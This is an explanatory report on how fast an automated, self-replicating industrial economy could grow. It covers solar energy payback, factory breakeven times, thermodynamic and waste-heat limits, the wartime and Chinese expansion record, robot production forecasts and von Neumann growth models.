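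Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026), in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems*, list the materials and energy that solar factories use, based on 83 factory assessments. These cover about 29 per cent of the world's polysilicon capacity but only 9 per cent of its module capacity. Cleaner producers may be over-represented, because the assessments come from French tenders that reward low carbon emissions. Stucki (2026), in *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, gives 16.6 to 19.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity for turning a square metre of wafers into cells, a figure from a study of 2018 manufacturing costs. At a sunny site, a square metre of good panel produces that much in about three weeks. Other steps, such as purifying silicon and making glass, frames and mounts, must therefore account for most of the year-long payback time.

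Energy payback does not limit the growth of solar power today. Philipps and Warmuth report that the market is growing by about 27 per cent a year. If installed capacity grows at that rate and payback takes a year, making new panels takes about a quarter of the energy the existing ones produce.

### A solar system designed to copy itself quickly

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder asks how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering advances. Most of the material in a present-day panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. A fleet that doubles every few weeks gains little from that durability, because year-old panels make up a negligible share of it. Binder therefore designs every component to last one year.

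The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 0.1 kg per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, generate the electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site, that square metre delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make the film alone in 28 hours.

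The rest of the system, which includes cables, voltage converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line, takes much more energy to build and raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Electrical equipment, mainly the power line, accounts for nearly two-thirds of that time.

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. A long power line without batteries needs about two and a half times as much conductor as one with them, because it has to carry the midday peak and then stands idle at night.

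| Design | Payback time | Shortest doubling time from payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long line, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| No long line, storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

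### Factories and delays

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. An ordinary factory spreads that energy over decades of output, but a system growing at rate r has to recover it faster, because its average machine is only 1/r old. Binder measures this energy with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. An aluminium smelting pot takes 2.6 terajoules to build. Each year it makes 810 tonnes of metal embodying 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in about 16 days.

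Multiplying each process's share of the payback time by its breakeven time, and adding up the results, gives a number B. The highest possible growth rate then satisfies

rT + r²B = 1

where the first term is the share of energy that goes into the power system and the second is the share that goes into factories. For the 1,000 km design with storage, T is 10.4 days and B is 154 days squared, so r is 0.054 a day and the doubling time is 13 days. At that rate, factories take 44 per cent of the energy.

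Delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Materials take two or three days to process and install, and a new field of panels has to wait for sunrise. Most plants take two or three weeks to build, but the hottest take up to five weeks because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Moving materials between sites adds more time, but the four designs double in ten days to a month even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

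Construction today takes far longer than a few weeks. If each plant took a year to build and used energy evenly over that year, the same equation would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. The power system would grow about 150-fold while a plant was under construction, so builders would have to start enough plants for a system 150 times as large as the one running. The system could supply the energy, but finding enough machines to build the plants would be much harder.

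### How close industry is to the thermodynamic floor

Better factories could reduce the embodied energy of the materials, but only down to a limit. Making a metal means breaking the bonds between its atoms and oxygen or sulphur, and the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for the whole change from natural raw material to product. Chemists call this the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. Binder's design uses these values:

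| Material | Energy used now (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper from its ore is negative because burning the sulphur in the ore releases more energy than freeing the metal consumes. In practice, copper production still needs a lot of energy, much of it for grinding ore.

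The figures for present energy use include fuel wasted by power stations, so they overstate the gap between present use and the minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have hardly changed that ratio. If every process reached its minimum, the 1,000 km design with storage would recover the energy used to build it in 3.4 days instead of 10.4. But saving the last of the wasted energy takes extra equipment, such as heat exchangers, and the system has only weeks to recover the resources used to build that equipment. The fastest-growing design might therefore not be the most energy-efficient.

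### Weaknesses in the ten-day estimate

No one has built this system, and some of its parts may not last a year. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, while a year has 8,760. Manufacturers don't yet make the double-layer perovskite panels at scale. Binder assumes they will be 25 per cent efficient, close to the 26.9 per cent laboratory record for perovskite cells that Philipps and Warmuth report.

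Short lifetimes matter little during rapid growth, because most of the equipment is new. If the whole system lasted three months instead of a year, it would still double in roughly 16 days. With a lifetime of one month, doubling would take about 38 days. Once growth stopped, however, replacing everything every three months would use more than a tenth of the power supply.

The factory estimates are less certain. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the power system and to estimate the size and construction time of plants for 36 processes. Binder then compared the size estimates for the ten most important processes with present-day industries, but did not check the construction times in this way. For the same energy throughput, most of the modeled equipment weighed between one-sixth as much and as much as its real counterpart. Two processes had heavier equipment, and the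 trucks weighed one-nineteenth as much because Binder assumes that they run day and night. Using today's equipment throughout would raise the doubling time from 13 days to 32, before any delays, so errors in plant size are unlikely to raise it to years.

The largest omission is everything outside the power system and its factories. Binder does not calculate how quickly industry could make the robots and chips that do the work, and accepts that their production may limit growth more than energy does. Sixteen days is therefore the shortest doubling time that this energy supply would allow, and the whole economy could grow much more slowly. Shortages of elements such as caesium could slow it further.

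### The heat a replicator must release

Binder's design relies on particular materials, but there have also been attempts to find an energy limit that applies to any replicator. Bacteria often divide, but nobody has ever seen one of the two resulting bacteria turn back into the food it was made from. According to the second law of thermodynamics, a process that is so much more likely to run forwards than backwards must increase total entropy, usually by releasing heat.

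England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this idea to derive a minimum for the heat. For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate g and reverts to its ingredients at rate δ, the result is

q/ε + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where q is the heat released per copy, Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy, and ε is a unit of thermal energy, about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Because of the logarithm, extra speed costs little. Doubling g raises the minimum by only 0.69 units per copy. Durability costs heat as well, since a lower δ also raises the minimum.

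To apply this to *E. coli*, England estimated the chance that all 1.6 billion peptide bonds holding a cell's proteins together would break by themselves during one division, given that a single bond lasts about 600 years. The minimum came to about 42 units of heat per bond, while a real cell releases about 220, a little over five times as much. The estimate is rough. A simpler calculation in a preprint from the year before, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), gave 75 units, which put the cell within three times the minimum.

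The 2013 minimum for the heat a bacterium releases as it grows is about 1 megajoule per kilogram of dry cells, and the actual heat is about 5 megajoules. Making a kilogram of steel takes 13 megajoules. This comparison makes the bacterium look more efficient than it is, because its broth supplies ready-made amino acids.

According to MIT News, the result shows that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law. England adds that the slowest chemical reactions in the cell probably limit growth much more than this minimum does, which agrees with the evidence on ribosomes.

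Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the formula doesn't limit growth. A replicator that often fell apart into its original ingredients would also have to form from them without a parent, so it would no longer depend on copying. Real replicators break down into waste products that differ from their original ingredients, and this process has no fixed connection with how they copy themselves. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum fell to 7.6 units for the entire cell, which releases about 50 billion times as much.

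Kolchinsky accepts the general link between heat and irreversibility, which *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) had derived in another way, but disputes using it as a speed limit for replicators. Even if England's reading is right, the minimum for living cells is far below the energy that factories use on metals, so it gives no useful limit for machines.

### Warming the planet

The waste heat from a large enough system can warm the whole Earth. The planet has a surface of 510 million square kilometres, so adding 1 watt to every square metre takes 510 terawatts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* gives present energy demand as 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts. Reaching 510 terawatts would take about a 25-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings.

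The warming this causes depends on how strongly the climate responds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. If that eventually warms the surface by 3°C, a common central estimate, each added watt per square metre causes about 0.8°C. The table assumes that all the energy comes from fuels or nuclear reactors:

| Doublings of present energy use | Power | Heat per square metre | Eventual warming |
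|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.04 watts | 0.03°C |
| 5 | 640 terawatts | 1.3 watts | 1.0°C |
| 6 | 1,280 terawatts | 2.5 watts | 1.9°C |
| 7 | 2,570 terawatts | 5.0 watts | 3.9°C |
| 8 | 5,140 terawatts | 10 watts | 7.7°C |

This warming would add to any from greenhouse gases. If doubling carbon dioxide caused 2°C or 5°C of warming instead of 3°C, any given temperature would arrive later or earlier, respectively, by less than one doubling time of the machine system.

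*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* uses a much more extreme threshold, the "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. At 15 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that the heat would become unsurvivable for people long before then. The 67-year figure is also too long, because the calculation starts from 255 kelvin (−18°C), the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. The surface is already at about 288 kelvin (15°C). Starting from that temperature, with the greenhouse effect unchanged, energy use would reach the limit one doubling sooner, a little over 13 doublings from now.

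Solar power is different because it uses energy that was already reaching the Earth. Sunlight that falls on bare ground mostly turns into heat there. A panel converts some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it. The total heat stays the same if the panel absorbs as much sunlight as the ground it covers.

Many solar panels absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover, which adds heat. If desert sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a dark panel reflects 10 per cent, then under average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs up to 50 watts more than the sand and delivers about 40 watts of electricity. The added heat is smaller than this difference because the air would have absorbed some of the light reflected by the sand. Over forest that reflects 15 per cent, the panel would add only about 10 watts. A nuclear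 plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 120 watts of heat to deliver the same 40 watts of electricity.

A large enough array of solar panels would still warm the planet. If land reflects about 25 per cent of sunlight on average, covering all of it with dark panels would add as much as 8 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 6°C of warming. Brightening other surfaces could offset this. A white sheet that reflects 80 per cent of sunlight, spread over desert sand, would reflect up to 90 watts per square metre more than the sand does, so a little over half a square metre of sheet could cancel the extra heat from a square metre of panel. White sheets could also offset heat from reactors, but this would take more land. Brighter surfaces could therefore raise the heat limit above the one a simple energy budget gives.

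### Cooling a dense factory

A factory can overheat long before the planet does. Each kilogram of a growing system releases heat at a rate of at most its growth rate multiplied by its embodied energy. For machines that take 13 megajoules per kilogram and double every 16 days, the limit is 6.5 watts per kilogram, so a 100-tonne factory would release up to 650 kilowatts. If it doubled every hour, it would release up to 250 megawatts. Over a disc 120 metres across, the size of NASA's proposed lunar factory, that is 22 kilowatts per square metre, about a hundred times average sunlight. Cooling is manageable for machines that double in weeks but very difficult for large machines that double in hours. *E. coli* releases nearly 3 kilowatts per kilogram of dry cells at full speed, but the cells lose heat easily because each is tiny and surrounded by liquid.

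Computers produce heat in even smaller spaces. A reader's comment on *The Kelvin Limit* cites a 2003 calculation that switches packed as tightly as physics allows would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, about a thousand times more than the surface of the Sun. So chip designers have to spread switches out or run them more slowly. Cooling also uses electricity. In the formula for a computing facility in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a cooler that removes four watts of heat for each watt it uses leaves at most four-fifths of the electricity for computing.

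Wind has to carry away the heat from a large industrial site. A site 10 km square that releases 1,000 watts per square metre produces 100 gigawatts of heat. If a wind of 5 metres per second mixes that heat through the lowest kilometre of air, the air warms by about 1.7°C as it crosses the site. A site 100 km square with the same heat per square metre would warm the air by 17°C. Builders could avoid this by leaving gaps between factories, though that would lengthen transport routes. They could also evaporate water, but removing 100 gigawatts would take about 40 cubic metres of water a second, as much as a small river carries.

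Cooling also slows replication, because coolers take energy to build. In Binder's design, the steel coolers make up about a tenth of the batteries' embodied energy.

### Does thermodynamics rule out explosive growth?

Some writers think these limits make very fast economic growth impossible. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's finding that erasing a bit of information must release a small minimum amount of heat. Real computers release much more. The paper argues that more efficient computers don't solve the problem because people respond by using more computing, and that faster product cycles also use more materials. Zhu and Zhu (2026) predict in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's limited capacity for heat will become the main bottleneck in the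 coming decades.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits will eventually stop growth but are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because the economy is still far from them. This is convincing for most of the limits it lists, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of computation, but waste heat is a much closer limit. If energy use rose in step with an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, and all the energy came from fuels or reactors, added heat would reach 1 watt per square metre in about 12 years.

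Those 12 years would still include a 25-fold expansion, and a system that doubled every year would complete the same expansion in less than five years. By this argument, warming limits the size of the economy much more than how fast it grows. Energy payback limits the speed of growth, but Binder's estimates suggest that better solar technology could shorten the payback time from about a year to a few weeks.

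Fast growth would also leave little time to react to the heat. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so temperatures would lag far behind energy use. If a system doubled yearly without using solar power or reflectors, the eventual warming it caused would rise from 1°C to nearly 8°C in three years, before most of the first degree had occurred.

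## Records of industrial expansion in war and peace

Energy payback would let a solar-powered industry double in about a year. Some industries with human workers have already grown that fast when government or market demand was strong enough. The best-known case is the American aircraft industry in the Second World War.

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The figures for later years come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces statistics.

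| Year | Military aircraft | Growth on the year before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 921 | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 6.5-fold | 4 months |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1-fold | More than 6 years |

The first jump is less reliable than the others because the two sources may not count the same planes. Nearly half of the 1940 total were trainers. Counting planes also understates the growth, because the planes became larger. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, reports that output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, which is a doubling about every nine months.

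Growth nearly stopped in 1944, largely because the armed forces needed few extra planes. In a review of 1944, now on the Bureau of Economic Analysis website, officials wrote that the country had mostly met its munitions needs without using its full capacity.

Shipyards sped up in a similar way. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery in December 1941. By 1943 the average was about 42 days. One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had built large sections of the ship beforehand, so the record, like the Cornell robot's two and a half minutes, excludes the time spent making the parts.

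American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, after Japan had cut off most of the natural supply. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reports that the government paid for 97 per cent of the plant construction.

### The slow start at Willow Run

Ford began building a bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941. The Henry Ford's museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the plant's rate as one B-24 bomber every 63 minutes. The plant took a long time to reach that rate. It delivered 24 finished bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Even in 1944, its best year, it averaged one every 2.2 hours, counting nights and holidays.

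Ford tried to set up a complete assembly line from the beginning and had great difficulty adapting car-making methods to aircraft. It started production later than most other manufacturers and needed more help from them than it expected. The government also enlarged the plans for the plant by about 200 per cent after Ford agreed to them.

Other new plants were also slow to start production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that by December 1941 none of the combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had completed a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants that had already expanded made most of the aircraft in the first year of the war. In December 1942, new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were still running at 20 per cent of capacity or less.

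The fastest growth in the aircraft table therefore came before the new plants could contribute much. A system that had to build its first factories from scratch would have spent those two years building them, with no output.

### Where the capacity came from

The Depression had left millions of workers without jobs. Gropman puts unemployment at 8.1 million in 1940 and 670,000 in 1944. Employment in the aircraft industry rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). Assembly lines made this possible by dividing skilled jobs into simpler ones that new workers could learn quickly. Monthly output per worker rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944, partly because people worked longer hours.

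Many machines had also been idle before the expansion. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) compares American and German metalworking, the industries that make vehicles, weapons and machinery. American metalworking output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944, while the number of machine tools rose only 1.7-fold, from 896,000 to 1,518,000. Output per tool therefore rose about 2.7-fold. Some of that increase came from better methods and more suitable machines, and some from running tools that had been idle in 1939, when output was 17 per cent below its 1929 level.

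Germany is a useful comparison because rearmament had already used up its spare workers by 1939. Its metalworking output only doubled over the same five years, while its stock of machine tools grew by a little more than half. Bombing and reliance on forced labour also held German industry back, so idle capacity can't explain the whole difference.

Britain and France began buying American military aircraft in 1938, and their money roughly quadrupled American capacity for making aircraft engines before the main American programme began in June 1940. According to the official history, these orders brought forward the peak of aircraft production by as much as a year. In 1940, aircraft companies bought more machine tools than car companies did for the first time. Shipments of machine tools, which had averaged $100 million a year between 1929 and 1938, reached $100 million a month from April 1942.

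Car companies also supplied a large share of capacity. Packard, Buick, Chevrolet and Studebaker built aircraft engines, and Chrysler made tanks. They were reluctant to convert at first. The historian Christopher Tassava describes resistance from executives in many industries, and aircraft manufacturers also opposed conversion because they feared new competitors. Most of the conversion came after the government stopped civilian car production.

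The US government removed much of the financial risk by paying 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. It could also set priorities, allocate scarce materials and requisition goods, and the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) covers these powers. From 1943 it distributed steel, copper and aluminium under a single plan. Progress could be very slow before the government used these powers. In the summer of 1940, seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33, because manufacturers were holding out for better terms on profits and tax.

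### One product and the whole economy

*The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* puts war production at 2 per cent of American output in 1939 and 40 per cent in 1943. Gropman also gives 40 per cent for 1944, and reports that total output grew by 52 per cent from 1939 to 1944. The rise in share from 2 to 40 per cent would alone have multiplied war production by 20. With the growth in total output, war production rose about 30-fold, while all other output fell by about 7 per cent.

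The wider the measure, the slower the growth:

| United States, 1939–44 | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, by number | 103-fold | 9 months |
| Metalworking output | 4.6-fold | 2.3 years |
| All industrial production | About 2-fold | About 5 years |
| Machine tools in metalworking | 1.7-fold | 6.6 years |
| National output | 1.5-fold | 8 years |
| Basic industrial materials (to 1943) | 1.4-fold | 9 years |

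Gropman says in one place that industrial production doubled and in another that it tripled. A doubling fits better with the Federal Reserve's index, which Time magazine reported in 1943 to be 89 per cent above its pre-war level and close to its ceiling. Even if production tripled, its doubling time was just over three years.

Industrial output rose by 45 per cent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 per cent in peacetime between 1921 and 1924. Gropman uses such figures to argue that there was no production "miracle". Both periods began with spare capacity, and 1921 was a year of deep recession.

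For a self-replicating system, the lower rows of the table matter more than the first. Aircraft output could double every nine months because aircraft production drew aluminium, tools and workers from other uses. A system that doubles as a whole must also double its metals, machine tools and power supply.

### Solar panels and batteries in China

Peacetime industries have sometimes grown almost as fast as wartime ones. Factories in China made about 125 gigawatts of solar modules in 2020 and about 500 in 2023, a doubling every 18 months. Output of vehicle batteries rose from about 83 gigawatt-hours in 2020 to 546 in 2022, doubling every nine months, the same pace as American warplanes. Output took two more years to double again, to about 1,100 gigawatt-hours, but that total also includes batteries for storing power.

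Chinese firms expanded production without wartime control over labour or materials, though local governments helped with land and cheap credit. Their growth slowed when they ran short of customers. Solar module output grew by less than a fifth in 2024, when factories could already make far more panels than buyers wanted and prices had collapsed.

These industries drew on the rest of the economy, as the aircraft plants had. Buyers of solar factories could order glass, aluminium frames and production equipment from existing suppliers. China's total industrial output grew by only about 6 per cent a year between 2020 and 2024, a doubling time of about 12 years.

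### How fast could robot production grow?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. They first look at how much past emergencies sped up production. The table gives their annual growth multipliers and the doubling time that each later rate implies.

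| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
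| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The figure for fighters looks a little high. By the official count, American factories made 1,689 fighters in 1940 and 38,895 in 1944. Output grew by an average factor of 2.2 a year, and growth slowed every year.

For the two products from the Ukraine war, growth depended heavily on the kind of factory needed. Ukrainian workshops went from making very few small attack drones to more than 2 million a year, at first without purpose-built factories, because they bought most of the motors, cameras and electronics from China. The worldwide growth rate in the table is much lower, presumably because it includes drones that other countries were already making. Shells, by contrast, need forges and explosives plants. American production of the standard 155-millimetre shell rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about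 40,000 three years later, well short of the target of 100,000.

Denain and Rivière find that in the cases they consider most comparable, the emergency multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply this range to robots and get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established types such as robotic arms. But the cases don't show that an emergency multiplies whatever growth rate came before it. Rubber and shells both started from no growth, and one then grew far faster than the other. Four-legged robots already double every ten months, so multiplying their growth factor by 2.2 gives fivefold growth a year, which is faster than anything in the table.

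### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also estimate what it would take to build the robots. With unlimited funding, a new factory in China could open in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Similar projects in the West usually take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. In a system that doubles every year, an eight-month build multiplies the effective cost of a plant by 1.6 and a two-year build multiplies it by four, according to the formula for construction lag.

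Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. The American aircraft industry added more than that during the Second World War, growing from 13 million to 167 million square feet by 1943. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the robot factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. These estimates exclude workers at suppliers, where the main shortage would probably occur.

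That shortage is of reducers, the precision gearboxes between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Torque sensors and precise position encoders would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors at about 4.5 million, while cameras and batteries are plentiful.

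Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to rise at least fourfold by 2030 under current plans, and think that 10- to 30-fold is plausible if demand soars. A 30-fold rise in three years would mean doubling every seven months, so the gear industry would have to grow as fast as wartime fighter production did. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each.

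The last two columns below are annual production rates for the end of 2030, assuming that demand soars at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Not given | Not given |
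| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | Not given | Not given |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Denain and Rivière doubt that production of humanoid robots can keep doubling every six months, because output is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) reports that the bank expected demand for 30,000 humanoids in 2026, slightly less than twice the 2025 output, whereas doubling every six months would give 64,000. Manufacturers are planning for much more, and Tesla intended to start production at the end of 2026 on a line designed to make a million robots.

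In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) gives a much higher estimate. He thinks production could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years, mainly by converting car factories. He assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels, so ten doublings would cut the price from $100,000 to about $11,000. The comparison with cars is reasonable by weight, since a billion 70-kilogram robots would weigh about half as much as the cars the world makes in a year. But the robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output, so gear makers would have to double production every five and a half months for five years. American tank and rubber production grew that fast, but from a very small base and for a shorter time.

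### What automation would change

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, though they expect these to speed up production after the first few waves, and they don't model AI directing the expansion.

The wartime record gives some support to the idea that workers were the main limit on total output. Between 1939 and 1944, manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million to 16.6 million and the average working week from 37.7 to 45.2 hours, so total hours worked nearly doubled, as did industrial output. According to Gropman, labour had become the major bottleneck by late 1943, when munitions output peaked. So many workers left that aircraft companies in 1942 had to hire 2,100 to gain 1,000. This limit would disappear if factories could make their own workers and those workers never left.

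AI might also ease a shortage of managers. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that listed the time needed to train and organise enough managers as one of the main limits on the speed of expansion. Once a company had the computers, it could copy an AI manager that already knew how to run an aircraft plant.

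Almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed a shortage of machine tools for delays at some point between 1940 and 1943, and more labour or better management would not have supplied tools that had not yet been built. Martin's Omaha plant had half of its tools by the date they were all due. Aluminium ran short next. Both shortages eased within about two years, and by the middle of 1943 the United States had a substantial surplus of machine tools. The 6.6-year doubling time for machine tools is therefore longer than it could have been if American industry had kept ordering them.

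The idle plant and convertible factories are harder to replace. In models of full automation where the economy doubles about once a year, all of industry must grow roughly five times as fast as American industry did in the war, without the spare capacity that a depression leaves. But a young robot industry could draw on the whole existing economy, including its car plants and steelworks, so wartime growth rates for single products are a fair guide to its first few years. An industry that starts at 1 per cent of the economy can double five times, to about a third of the total, by taking resources from other industries. It could double only once more in this way before it had to build nearly everything it added.

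## Economic estimates for a fully automated economy

Once a robot economy has to build nearly all of its own new equipment, its growth rate depends on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment can make more. Von Neumann worked out the mathematics in the 1930s. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

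### An economy with two products

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power plants. One machine can build two machines a year, or one power plant. Building a machine takes one unit of energy, building a plant takes two, and each plant supplies four units a year. If the economy adds m machines and p plants a year while growing at the rate g, then

m = g(0.5m + p)

p = g(m + 2p)/4

The first bracket is the number of machines needed to do the year's building. In the second equation, (m + 2p)/4 is the number of plants needed to power that work. The solution is g = 1 a year, with two machines for every plant. For example, 200 machines and 100 plants are just enough to build at a rate of 200 machines and 100 plants a year. If new equipment starts work immediately, the economy doubles in 8.3 months.

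Doubling the plants' productivity raises the growth rate g only to 1.33, because the economy then runs short of machines. If energy were free, the economy could stop building plants and g would be 2, and growing faster than that would require better machines.

The starting mix matters too. With 200 machines and only 20 plants, most machines would stand idle for lack of power. If the economy put all its energy into new plants, it would take about ten months to reach 100 and would make no machines in that time.

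### Binder's estimate for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries, using input-output tables for 2017. The equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry. A records the materials and services that each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace because of wear, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g that satisfies the equation without any industry's output being negative.

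In a fully automated economy, robots and computers replace workers. Every industry buys computing in proportion to all its labour, and robot bodies in proportion to its physical labour. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If it does the work of 130 people who each earn $70,000 a year, it pays for itself in under three weeks.

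| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Free labour, no idle machines during existing shifts | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Robots and computers at central cost, factories run as now | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with factories run as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Also twice the mining equipment, and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
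| The same, with factories running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency running, mining and lags, with some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

The emergency rows use the output that manufacturers told the Census Bureau they could reach in a national emergency. Longer factory hours affect the growth rate much more than the cost of robots, which lowers it only from 0.61 to 0.56 in the central case. The last row applies a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and consuming later.

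Tables for other rich countries give similar results, although they group industries more coarsely. Binder left Ireland out of the average because multinational companies book profits there from factories elsewhere, which makes Irish capital look far more productive than it is.

The central estimate of 0.79 assumes today's energy supply, which depends heavily on fossil fuels. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

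### How delays slow growth

The effect of construction lag is easiest to see in an economy with one product. Suppose its equipment makes a times its own value each year, and each new piece starts work after a delay τ. The growth rate then satisfies

r = a e^(−rτ)

which has the same form as the equation for ribosome assembly. With a equal to 1 a year and no delay, the economy doubles in 8.3 months. A delay of half a year slows this to 11.8 months, and a delay of two years to 19.5.

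Delays matter more when equipment is more productive. If a were 10 per year, the economy would double in 25 days without a delay and in a little over three months with a delay of half a year. The delay makes the doubling time nearly four times as long, compared with less than one and a half times as long in the first economy. Once delays are the main limit on growth, opening plants sooner speeds growth more than making them more productive does.

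### Choosing methods for fast growth

Companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Binder argues that a robot economy would use different methods, and estimates that it could double in four to eight months without any new technology. All rows below include delays for each industry and assume emergency running.

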